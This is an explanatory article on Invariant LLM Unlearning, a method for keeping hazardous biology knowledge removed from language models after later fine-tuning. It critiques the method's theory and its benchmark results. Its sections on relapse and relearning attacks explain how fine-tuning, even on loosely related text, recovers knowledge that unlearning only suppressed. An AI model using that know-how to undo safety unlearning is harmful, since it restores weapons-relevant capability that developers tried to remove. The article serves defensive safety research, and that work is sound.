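# Invariant LLM Unlearning: Making Unlearning Survive Later Fine-Tuning

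## Why does fine-tuning bring back what a model was made to forget?

Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) is a training method for large language models (LLMs). It aims to prevent knowledge removed from a model from returning when someone later trains the model on something else. Developers remove the knowledge through machine unlearning, or unlearning, which is further training meant to take chosen knowledge out of a finished model while keeping its other abilities. They may want to do this because the model has memorized private data or copyrighted books, or because it has learned things that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Most of the work on ILU concerns this dangerous knowledge.

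In principle, a developer could retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats such a retrained model as the ideal that unlearning should imitate. Retraining is usually far too expensive, so in practice developers briefly fine-tune the existing model, which means they continue training it on a comparatively small dataset. Because this kind of unlearning is itself fine-tuning, a later run of fine-tuning can undo it.

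### The unlearning objective

The methods that matter here use two datasets. The forget set $D_f$ holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set $D_r$ holds ordinary text that stands for everything the model should still be able to do. Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize a weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still does well on the retain set. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. This sum doesn't account for later changes to the weights, so a solution whose forgetting is undone by a hundred steps of unrelated training can score as well as one that lasts.

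The simplest forget loss is ordinary training in reverse, or gradient ascent: push down the probability of the forget text, without limit. Zhang and colleagues found that this soon wrecks the whole model, which begins to produce gibberish. Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse half and puts the forget data there:

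$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the forget text $y$ after the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. In the gradient of the loss, each example contributes its gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor equals 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks toward 0 as the text becomes less probable, so NPO gradually stops lowering the probability of text that is already improbable.

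Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Before training, RMU draws a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it fixed. The forget loss pulls the activations on forget data toward a scaled-up copy of it:

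$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at one chosen layer, $L$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ sets the scale. When the input is a biology passage, the later layers therefore receive a large, meaningless signal that they cannot process. The retain loss is also a squared distance, between the new and the original activations on harmless text. Li and colleagues change the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

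### Measuring what is gone

The same work introduced the usual benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors to hazardous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it, because publishing the hazardous knowledge itself would defeat the purpose. RMU does not train on these questions, and its forget set for biology consists of research papers.

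Results on WMDP are often given as forget quality (FQ), which is one minus the accuracy on the forget test. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right, so complete ignorance corresponds to an FQ of 0.75. An FQ far above 0.75 would be suspicious, because a model has to contain the right answers to avoid them systematically. Zephyr-7B-beta, the open chat model in most of the ILU experiments, starts at an FQ of 0.36, answering 64% of the questions correctly.

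Li and colleagues reported that RMU lowered the score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that the biology part has 1,273 questions. With that many, guessing would seldom score more than about two and a half points away from 25%, so the unlearned model is close to chance but still above it.

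### The relapse

The low score lasts only until someone trains the model again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this at the start of *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, which proposed ILU. They took Zephyr models unlearned with NPO or RMU and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or AGNews, a task of sorting news articles into four categories. Neither dataset is about biology, but the removed biology knowledge came back as the models improved at the new task. RMU began with higher forget quality than NPO but lost it faster.

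The paper's fuller results put numbers on the relapse. Converted from forget quality into the share of WMDP questions answered correctly, they are:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | During GSM8K fine-tuning | During AGNews fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 64% | 63% | 64% |
| After NPO | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| After RMU | 32% | 59% | 58% |

The last two columns are averages over three points in the fine-tuning run (a quarter of the way through, halfway and the end).

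The top row is a control. Fine-tuning the original model on mathematics or news taught it no biology, so the answers that reappeared in the unlearned models must have come from their own weights. RMU had lowered the score by 32 percentage points, and on average 27 of them returned during the mathematics training. Only 5 of the 16 points that NPO had removed came back. NPO therefore seems more robust, but it had removed much less to begin with and left a model that still answered nearly half of the questions.

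### Accident and attack

Wang and colleagues simulated downstream fine-tuning there, in which someone trains an unlearned model for their own purpose without intending to restore what it forgot. A typical case would be a school-software company that wants a mathematics tutor. The danger is that the company would not think to test its tutor for knowledge of virology, and would pass on a model that had regained the hazardous knowledge.

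In a relearning attack, an attacker deliberately fine-tunes the model on the forget data, or on similar text, to recover the knowledge, and can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a small amount of loosely related public text can be enough to reverse the common unlearning methods.

A defense against accidental relearning may not hold against a deliberate attack. A company that fine-tunes a model picks its data without regard to the removed knowledge, so the unlearning only has to survive ordinary fine-tuning. Against an attacker, it has to survive the most damaging training run that person can find and afford. ILU is designed for the accidental case, and evidence about one threat should not count as evidence about the other.

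### Suppressed or removed

Both threats exist because an unlearning method can suppress knowledge instead of removing it from the weights. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights but no longer reaches the output. A model gets the same low score on a test like WMDP either way.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made the distinction exact. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Imagine that history had gone the other way and that the training data had said so. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the weights afterwards should not be predictably different between the two histories. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning process, removal means

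$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an experiment. They collected facts that are independent of each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearned all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't help the model date another, so correct answers about the held-back facts must come from information still in the weights. For facts from the original training, the models recovered at least 88% of their accuracy before unlearning. This held for RMU and two other methods (NPO was not among them), at settings where unlearning had only slightly reduced the model's general ability. Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning before unlearning were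 harder to recover. Benchmarks that teach a model new material and then unlearn it may therefore make a method look more robust than it is.

Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than mask knowledge, because linear probes trained on models unlearned with RMU did only slightly better than chance. Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Deeb and Roger answered that a probe can find information in the activations but is too weak to detect information in the weights. Their reading seems better given how RMU works. Once RMU has scrambled the signal at one layer, the activations after it may carry nothing useful to a probe, even though the layers that RMU never touched still store the same information. The GSM8K result also supports their reading, since training on school mathematics could not have supplied the missing biology.

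That still leaves open why the blockage gives way so easily. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the reason in the geometry of the activations. They ran the forget set through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and sorted the directions in activation space by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning moves the activations mainly along these, and a relearning attack moves them back, often by more than 90% of the distance, while changes along the minor directions tend to stay. Their simplified theory gives the share of the change that an attack reverses along direction $k$ as roughly

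$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a positive constant. By this formula a direction with a hundred times the variance needs a hundredth of the steps. On this account, the usual methods do their work in exactly the place where it is cheapest to undo.

The theory assumes that the new training data share their dominant directions with the forget set. That is reasonable when an attacker trains on related text. It might also be true of mathematics problems such as those in GSM8K, since Xiao and colleagues describe the dominant directions as widely shared across samples. But their measurements concern relearning attacks, so extending them to GSM8K is conjecture.

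### Models that anyone can train

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. Li and colleagues left fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model because, they reasoned, a company with a closed model can always apply unlearning last, just before it serves the model to users. If a customer fine-tunes the model through the company's interface, the company can unlearn again. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and can't apply unlearning after others fine-tune them, so any resistance to relearning must already be in the weights at release. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their approach does not deal with relearning in that setting.

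Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data instead of unlearning it later, which leaves nothing for fine-tuning to uncover. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised the full weights by November 4. Moonshot had kept cyberattack material out of training to limit misuse, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The effect was modest. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filter and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot's Kimi announcement describes the new model as K3 with further training, so the filter presumably affected only the added training. Filtering out knowledge that an existing model already holds would mean running the original training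 again, which Deeb and Roger regard as impractical, so unlearning is the remaining option for such knowledge, if it can be made to last.

ILU is an attempt to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. Changsheng Wang, Sijia Liu and colleagues at Michigan State University and IBM Research posted the method in June 2025, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July and revised the paper in October. ILU keeps the forget and retain losses of NPO or RMU and adds a penalty computed on a fine-tuning dataset. Wang and colleagues claim that one such dataset, unrelated to the removed knowledge, is enough to protect the unlearning against fine-tuning tasks not used in training, and that users can still fine-tune the model for those tasks about as well as before.

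## How does ILU try to make unlearning last?

The penalty comes from invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* for a different problem. A model trained to tell cows from camels may rely on the background, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. It then fails on a cow at the beach. But suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass differs between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape does not, so comparing the countries during training can show which link is reliable.

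In IRM each such source of data is an environment. The model has two parts, a representation $\Phi$ that turns the input into features and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

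Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If $\Phi$ kept the background, the best classifier would give grass a different weight in each country, so no single $w$ could meet both constraints.

This is a two-level problem, because checking the constraints for any candidate $\Phi$ means solving a separate training problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore devised a cheaper version, IRMv1. Only the combination of $w$ and $\Phi$ affects the predictions, so they fixed $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ become the whole model. The constraint is then that multiplying the model's output by any other number would not lower the loss. At the best multiplier the loss has zero slope, and IRMv1 adds the square of that slope to the loss as a penalty:

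$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Wang and colleagues made two substitutions. The unlearning loss replaces the ordinary training loss, and a fine-tuning dataset $D$ serves as the environment. With a single dataset, which is the default, ILU minimizes

$$\ell_f(\theta;D_f)+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell_D(w\cdot\theta)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

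The first two terms are the forget and retain losses of NPO or RMU. The third uses $\ell_D$, the ordinary loss for learning $D$ (usually GSM8K), and $w\cdot\theta$ is the model with its output multiplied by $w$. The idea is that if the unlearned model is already at a stationary point of the fine-tuning loss, where the loss has no slope, fine-tuning will not change it and the knowledge will stay gone. Unlike the tamper-resistance method TAR, ILU doesn't simulate fine-tuning runs during training, so it needs much less compute.

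In IRM, all the environments pose the same task under different conditions, and the loss and the penalty use the same data. After the substitutions, ILU computes the loss on biology papers and Wikipedia text but the penalty on school mathematics. Arjovsky and colleagues noted that a useless model whose output is always zero also gets a penalty of zero, and they relied on the training loss to rule it out. ILU has no term that trains the model to do well on $D$, so it relies on the retain loss to rule out such a model.

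### The penalty worked by hand

The paper on ILU does not spell out what this slope is for a language model. The derivation that follows is not from Wang and colleagues. It assumes that $w$ multiplies the logits, the scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. With $z_k$ for the logits, $p_k$ for the probabilities and $y$ for the correct token, the loss on one token is $-w z_y+\log\sum_k e^{w z_k}$, and its slope at $w=1$ is

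$$\sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

This is the average logit, weighted by probability, minus the logit of the correct token.

If a model gives two possible tokens logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88.1% and 11.9%, and the probability-weighted average logit is 1.76. When the first token is correct, the slope of the loss is 1.76 − 2 = −0.24, so a larger $w$, meaning more confidence, would lower the loss. When the second is correct, the slope is +1.76, so less confidence would lower the loss. Over a dataset of such predictions in which the second token is correct with frequency $q$, the average slope is $-0.24+2q$. It is zero when $q$ is 11.9%, the probability the model gives to the second token. If $q$ were 30%, the average slope would be 0.36 and its square 0.13.

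The penalty therefore measures whether the model's confidence is right, not whether its answers are correct. A model that gave these probabilities and was always correct would have a penalty of 0.06, while one that gave them and was wrong 11.9% of the time would have a penalty of zero. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) derives the same zero-slope condition for temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one constant so that confidence better matches accuracy. If the ILU penalty is zero, temperature scaling on $D$ would not change the model. This condition is weaker than good calibration, because overconfidence on some tokens can cancel underconfidence on others.

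Lowering the penalty also differs from training on $D$. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that, for a single example with two possible labels, the IRMv1 gradient is the ordinary training gradient times a coefficient that can become negative, so training can alternate between learning an example and unlearning it. In the two-token case, when the wrong token has the higher logit, the penalty for a single prediction grows with its lead, so lowering the penalty draws the two logits together. When the correct token is ahead, the penalty peaks at a lead of about 1.28 logits. Lowering the penalty makes the model more confident in the right answer if the lead is above that value and less confident if it is below. ILU averages over batches of 48 GSM8K examples, so the direction of the change depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on the batch as a whole.

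### Stationary in one direction

Wang and colleagues describe ILU as optimizing the model "to remain stationary under fine-tuning perturbations". The penalty controls far less than that. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its last activations by an output matrix $W$, so scaling the logits by $w$ has the same effect as scaling $W$, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial \ell_D}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}=\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \ell_D}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

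The right-hand side is the slope of the fine-tuning loss along a single direction in weight space, in which all the output weights grow in proportion. Zephyr has about seven billion weights, and the loss can be steep in any direction at right angles to this one while the penalty is zero. Wang and colleagues correctly say that the penalty enforces a necessary condition for optimality, but their argument about fine-tuning requires a sufficient one.

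A fully stationary model would be undesirable anyway. If the GSM8K loss had no slope in any direction, fine-tuning on GSM8K would leave the model unchanged, and it would learn no mathematics. ILU models learn new tasks about as well as models unlearned without the penalty, so they are not stationary, and their robustness must have another cause.

The ILU models' ability to learn new tasks also matters because a model that responds weakly to every update would show little relearning too, as Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage*. In their own experiments, they trained a defense on models that had undergone a simulated relearning update, while keeping the updated model close to a reference model on harmless data. When the reference had received the same update, the defended model resisted relearning and learned new tasks better than the undefended one. When it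 had not, relearning was about as low, but the defended model was less accurate on new tasks than the undefended one. Low relearning alone would therefore be poor evidence for ILU, and Wang and colleagues were right to measure fine-tuning accuracy as well.

What would protect the unlearning is a relation between two gradients. A small fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the forget loss by approximately

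$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_f\cdot\nabla\ell_D$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the step does not change the forget loss, however much mathematics the model learns from it. If they point the same way, the step deepens the forgetting. ILU's penalty contains no forget data and does not directly control the inner product of these gradients. Training on the penalty and the forget loss together might still make the inner product less harmful, but the derivation from IRM does not guarantee this.

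### One environment instead of several

IRM identifies what is stable by comparing environments, but default ILU has only one. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why this is a problem. Suppose a model assigns some patients a 90% chance of being ill, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The mismatch is a sign that the model relies on something unstable. Data from one hospital could not reveal the mismatch, and even a model that always predicts that hospital's overall rate of illness would be perfectly calibrated there.

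Mixing the sources together doesn't solve this. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that when a dataset pools several environments without recording which example came from which, the same data could have arisen from processes with different stable features, so no method can identify the right ones without further assumptions. ILU's penalty uses GSM8K as a single pool of this kind.

Having several environments is not always enough. Arjovsky and colleagues proved their guarantee only for linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the number of dimensions in the data. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a linear model in which $d_e$ features vary between environments. IRM recovers the predictor that ignores these features only if there are more than $d_e$ environments; otherwise, a solution that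 uses them scores better. By that count, a single environment is enough only when no features vary. For nonlinear models, they constructed a predictor that has a penalty close to zero and matches the ideal predictor on almost all the training data. In a new environment that is different enough, it behaves as if IRM had never been applied.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the scalar $w$ has a flaw that, in some cases, no number of environments can fix. In one of their examples, a model predicts a label from two clues. One clue is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The other is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the second and 90% in the test. The test loss was 0.18 for IRM with an unrestricted classifier, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for IRM with a scalar $w$. Yoshida and Naganuma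 (2024) concluded in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* that, in practice, no approximation of IRM generally beat well-tuned ordinary training.

These results mean that IRM provides no guarantee that ILU will work. They don't prove that ILU fails, because they concern a fixed model applied to new data, whereas unlearning has to last when the model's own weights change.

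Wang and colleagues use a single dataset because it requires less data and no knowledge of what users will later train on. In their experiments, computing the penalty on three datasets also made unlearning no more robust than using GSM8K alone. They suggest that several datasets make the optimization harder because the unlearning direction has to fit several fine-tuning directions. That may be true, but IRM depends on the additional environments to work. If they add nothing here, ILU's benefit probably doesn't come from invariance in IRM's sense. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023), which three of the ILU researchers wrote with others, examines IRM's weaknesses. It recommends small training batches and evaluation in several environments, and proposes an improved variant that returns to the two-level problem. ILU uses the plain IRMv1 penalty instead.

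### Which way the weights move

The paper also offers a geometric explanation. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before some training, treated as a direction. Wang and colleagues compared such directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. They did this for NPO with and without the GSM8K penalty:

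| Directions compared | NPO | NPO with ILU |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, and fine-tuning the original model | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Fine-tuning after unlearning, and unlearning | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning after unlearning, and fine-tuning the original model | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The paper's argument depends on the middle row. Fine-tuning after NPO partly reverses the weight changes made by unlearning, while fine-tuning after ILU moves the weights almost at right angles to those changes. This explains why unlearning lasts better than stationarity does, because it allows for the model to change and learn while the unlearning stays in place.

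The bottom row suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues also propose that an unlearned model drifts back toward its old knowledge if its fine-tuning direction aligns with the original model's. By this criterion, ILU does worse than NPO, at 0.36 against 0.16. They report both numbers but base their conclusion on the middle row. The higher figure could be a good sign if it means that an ILU model learns a new task more as the original model would, but then the criterion doesn't measure robustness.

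Cosines also don't measure how far the weights moved. With a cosine of −0.41, fine-tuning would have reversed 41% of the movement from unlearning if it moved the weights as far as unlearning had, but only about 4% if it moved them a tenth as far. Even with these distances, we would have a rough guide to how much knowledge fine-tuning restored, since a small change in a sensitive direction can restore more than a large change in a less sensitive one.

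The −0.92 is odd because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to right angles. Wang and colleagues themselves define an unrelated dataset as one whose task vector has a cosine near zero with that of the forget set, and they give GSM8K and WMDP as an example. They expect unlearning and ordinary fine-tuning to point in opposite directions because fine-tuning on unrelated data cannot by itself cause unlearning, but that would also be true if the two were at right angles. If the figure is right, NPO's unlearning and ordinary fine-tuning have a great deal in common, and it would be worth finding out what.

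The cosines come from one comparison based on NPO, and the paper gives none for RMU, where ILU helps more. They show the direction in which the weights moved, but not whether the IRM penalty was needed to move them that way. A simple control would be to put GSM8K in the retain set and train on it with the ordinary loss. If that produced the same cosines and the same robustness, exposure to GSM8K would be enough without the penalty. The paper's main comparisons don't include this control. Wang and colleagues leave a deeper theoretical understanding of the mechanism to future work.

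### How strong a penalty

In the theory of IRM, a larger $\lambda$ brings the penalty closer to the original constraint, and the two match only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. In ILU, however, Wang and colleagues found that values above 0.1 can harm forgetting. At 0.05, forgetting looked good before fine-tuning but did not survive it. The results in the main text therefore leave only a narrow range of usable values around 0.1.

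The appendix, however, gives a search range for $\lambda$ of 0.1 to 2.0. According to the main text, almost all the values in that range risk causing damage, and the paper does not explain the mismatch. It might be partly because NPO and RMU have forget losses on different scales, so the same $\lambda$ may affect them differently. The natural starting point for reproducing ILU is 0.1, since it is the only value that fits both the main text and the appendix.

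## How much removed knowledge stays removed under ILU?

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B-beta with RMU or NPO, with and without the ILU penalty. They then fine-tuned each model on six unrelated tasks, one at a time: GSM8K, AGNews, SST-2 (telling whether a movie review is positive), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and QQP (recognizing when two Quora questions mean the same thing). They stopped fine-tuning when accuracy on the new task changed by less than 1% over three epochs, or passes through the data.

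They measured what survived by robust accuracy (RA), which is forget quality averaged over three points in the fine-tuning run, the last of them at its end. A higher RA means that less knowledge came back. Fine-tuning accuracy (FA) is the score on the new task. The RA and FA columns below are averages over the six tasks, and the name in brackets is the dataset used for the penalty:

| Model | Forget quality before fine-tuning | RA | MMLU before fine-tuning | FA |
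|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 0.36 | 0.37 | 58.15 | 82.50 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 57.46 | 82.43 |
| RMU with ILU(GSM8K) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 57.64 | 82.32 |
| RMU with ILU(three datasets) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 57.41 | 81.88 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 56.69 | 80.30 |
| NPO with ILU(GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 55.50 | 81.18 |
| NPO with ILU(three datasets) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 51.65 | 80.97 |

Across the six tasks, the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP rose from 32% to an average of 58% without the penalty, but only to 35% with it. The paper reports this as a 23% improvement in robustness, meaning 23 percentage points, the difference between 0.65 and 0.42 (one minus each accuracy). The relative gain is about 55%.

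ILU improves NPO by nine points. Four of those points were there before any fine-tuning, because the penalty also removed more knowledge at the start, and the other five come from keeping it removed during fine-tuning. On average, fine-tuning did not undo any of the unlearning from NPO with ILU, but the model still answered 44% of the questions correctly throughout, so RMU with ILU is the better choice for someone who wants the knowledge gone.

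RA averages forget quality over three points, so it could hide a late collapse. A model whose forget quality falls from 0.65 to 0.55 to 0.45 gets the same RA as one that stays at 0.55, although a downstream user keeps only the final model. This doesn't seem to have happened with ILU. Wang and colleagues also plotted forget quality epoch by epoch, and it fell only slightly, even after accuracy on the new task had leveled off. The paper gives single figures without error bars, so differences of two or three points between tasks may mean nothing, but a 23-point difference that recurs across six tasks probably reflects a real effect.

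The results for individual tasks support the claim that ILU carries over to other tasks, and they are one more reason to doubt that it works by making the model stationary on GSM8K, the dataset that the penalty used. If stationarity were the explanation, ILU should protect best against training on GSM8K. With RMU, however, RA was 0.64 after training on GSM8K, lower than for AGNews, WinoGrande, MNLI or QQP and higher only than for SST-2. The differences are small, but they show no sign of extra protection on GSM8K.

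### What the penalty costs

For RMU, the penalty hardly changed MMLU or fine-tuning accuracy on average. Wang and colleagues write that ILU improves fine-tuning accuracy over both baselines, but the average rose only for NPO, by 0.9 points, and fell by 0.1 points for RMU. The RMU model with ILU did worse on GSM8K, AGNews and WinoGrande and better on the other three tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that invariance smooths the loss landscape, making new tasks easier to learn, but they did not measure smoothness, and RMU showed no average gain that this effect could explain.

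NPO with ILU(GSM8K) lost 1.2 points on MMLU. That would be a modest loss for the extra durability if MMLU captured the damage, but the models' written answers make it doubtful that it does.

### Which data to use for the penalty

With RMU as the base, Wang and colleagues computed the penalty on GSM8K, AGNews or WinoGrande alone, on all three together, and on the forget set. Every version resisted fine-tuning better than plain RMU. Each of the three datasets used alone worked better than the forget set, even though only the forget set is related to the removed knowledge.

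Invariant LLM Unlearning argues that the two parts of the objective conflict when the penalty is computed on the forget set. The forget loss lowers accuracy on that set, while the penalty may raise it to reach a stationary point. This is plausible, though the penalty need not restore any knowledge. It rewards calibrated confidence, so a model that gave every token the same logit would have zero penalty on biology text without knowing any biology. But NPO and RMU don't produce such even uncertainty. NPO makes the true text very improbable, which leaves the model confident in something else, and a penalty on the same text would push against that confidence.

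Using three datasets instead of GSM8K alone made little difference for RMU. RA was 0.64 against 0.65, and the three-dataset version did better on SST-2 and MNLI. For NPO, the three-dataset version was clearly worse, and it lowered MMLU from 56.69 to 51.65.

Besides the need to fit several fine-tuning directions, which Wang and colleagues blame, batch size could be part of the reason. At each step ILU used 48 examples from a single dataset, or 16 from each of the three. Squaring the average slope of a batch of $n$ examples overstates the true square by $\sigma^2/n$ on average, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between examples. If the variance is similar in all three datasets, the total error is

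$$3\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{16} = 9\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{48}$$

or nine times the error with one dataset. At the same $\lambda$, much more of the penalty would then be noise. An experiment with 48 examples from each dataset would show whether the trouble lies in the number of datasets or in the size of the batches.

### News and Harry Potter

Wang and colleagues also tested ILU on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning particular texts. One part uses BBC news articles and the other uses the Harry Potter books. MUSE measures verbatim recall, by how closely the model's continuation of a passage overlaps with the real one, and factual knowledge, by questions about the content. The comparison covers NPO with and without ILU(GSM8K), but not RMU. The scores after fine-tuning are averages over the same six tasks:

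| Score on the forget set | Original model | NPO before | NPO after | ILU before | ILU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, verbatim recall | 58.4 | 2.5 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| News, factual knowledge | 63.9 | 40.8 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Books, verbatim recall | 99.8 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Books, factual knowledge | 59.4 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 0.0 | 23.8 |

The contrast between NPO and ILU is most striking after training on WinoGrande. The NPO model's verbatim recall of the news returned to 57.27, almost the original level, while the ILU model's stayed at 0. But the ILU model also learned WinoGrande less well, reaching 59.0% accuracy against 67.4% on a task where guessing gets half the answers right, so part of the contrast may come from the ILU model changing less. MNLI is a fairer comparison because the two models learned it about equally well (84.5% with ILU and 85.2% without). After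 MNLI training, recall rose to 32.54 under NPO and again stayed at 0 under ILU. The main text reports a score of 0 for ILU after every task, but the paper's table lists 0.46 after GSM8K and 2.07 after QQP, which are too small to change the overall result.

ILU was much less successful with factual knowledge. On the news, the score didn't rise on average during fine-tuning, but it started at 47.0, nearly three-quarters of the original model's score. Plain NPO removed more, leaving a score of 40.8, but it also did more harm to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. On the books, both methods brought factual knowledge down to 0, and fine-tuning then raised it to between 14 and 31 under ILU, depending on the task. The highest figure came from GSM8K, the dataset used in the penalty. GSM8K may be a harsh test, since it also brought back the most book knowledge under plain NPO.

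On the Harry Potter books, ILU also started out with less of the knowledge it was meant to retain, scoring 45.2 before fine-tuning compared with 57.2 for NPO. Fine-tuning raised ILU's score to an average of 60.7, so some of the Harry Potter knowledge may have returned because fine-tuning repaired the model generally.

MUSE is probably an easy test of durability, because its models learned the texts by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning, and Deeb and Roger found that recovery is harder in this case. A reader might also notice something odd about the zeros after fifteen minutes with an ILU model, because a model that wrote normal English would share some words with a news article by chance, even if it had never read the article.

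### What the models write

The paper's sample outputs suggest that ILU models often don't write normal English on these subjects. Given the opening of an article about the herpes virus, an ILU model built on NPO produced strings of slashes and asterisks both before and after fine-tuning. One built on RMU repeated words such as "raw" and "text" on separate lines. Wang and colleagues present these samples as evidence that the unlearning lasted, since NPO and RMU models without ILU went back to writing fluent sentences about the virus after fine-tuning.

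Another prompt in the paper describes mRNA vaccines as a significant achievement in the history of vaccination. That sentence is safe to continue, and the fine-tuned NPO and RMU models did so normally, with a remark about combating infectious diseases, while the ILU model repeated the word "get" over and over. A mathematics tutor built on such a model would not pass on hazardous knowledge, but it might fail to answer coherently when a child asked about vaccines.

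*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark study from the same group, gives a broader view than a few samples can. It tested twelve kinds of unlearned model on WMDP questions answered in free text, using a classifier to judge whether each response implied the correct answer. The original model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, succeeded on 70% of the questions. The share was 16% after RMU, 2% after NPO and 0% after NPO with the ILU penalty (labelled NPO+IRM in the paper).

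A model that cannot write an answer at all would score zero, the same as one that had unlearned perfectly. Fan and colleagues found that NPO lowers the scores of all four answer options together, and that the free text comes out malformed. The damage can spread far beyond biology. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO model scored 72% on MMLU, close to the RMU model's 76%, but it solved none of the GSM8K problems, while the RMU model solved 90%. MMLU only requires a model to choose among given answers, so a model can score well on it after losing the ability to write them.

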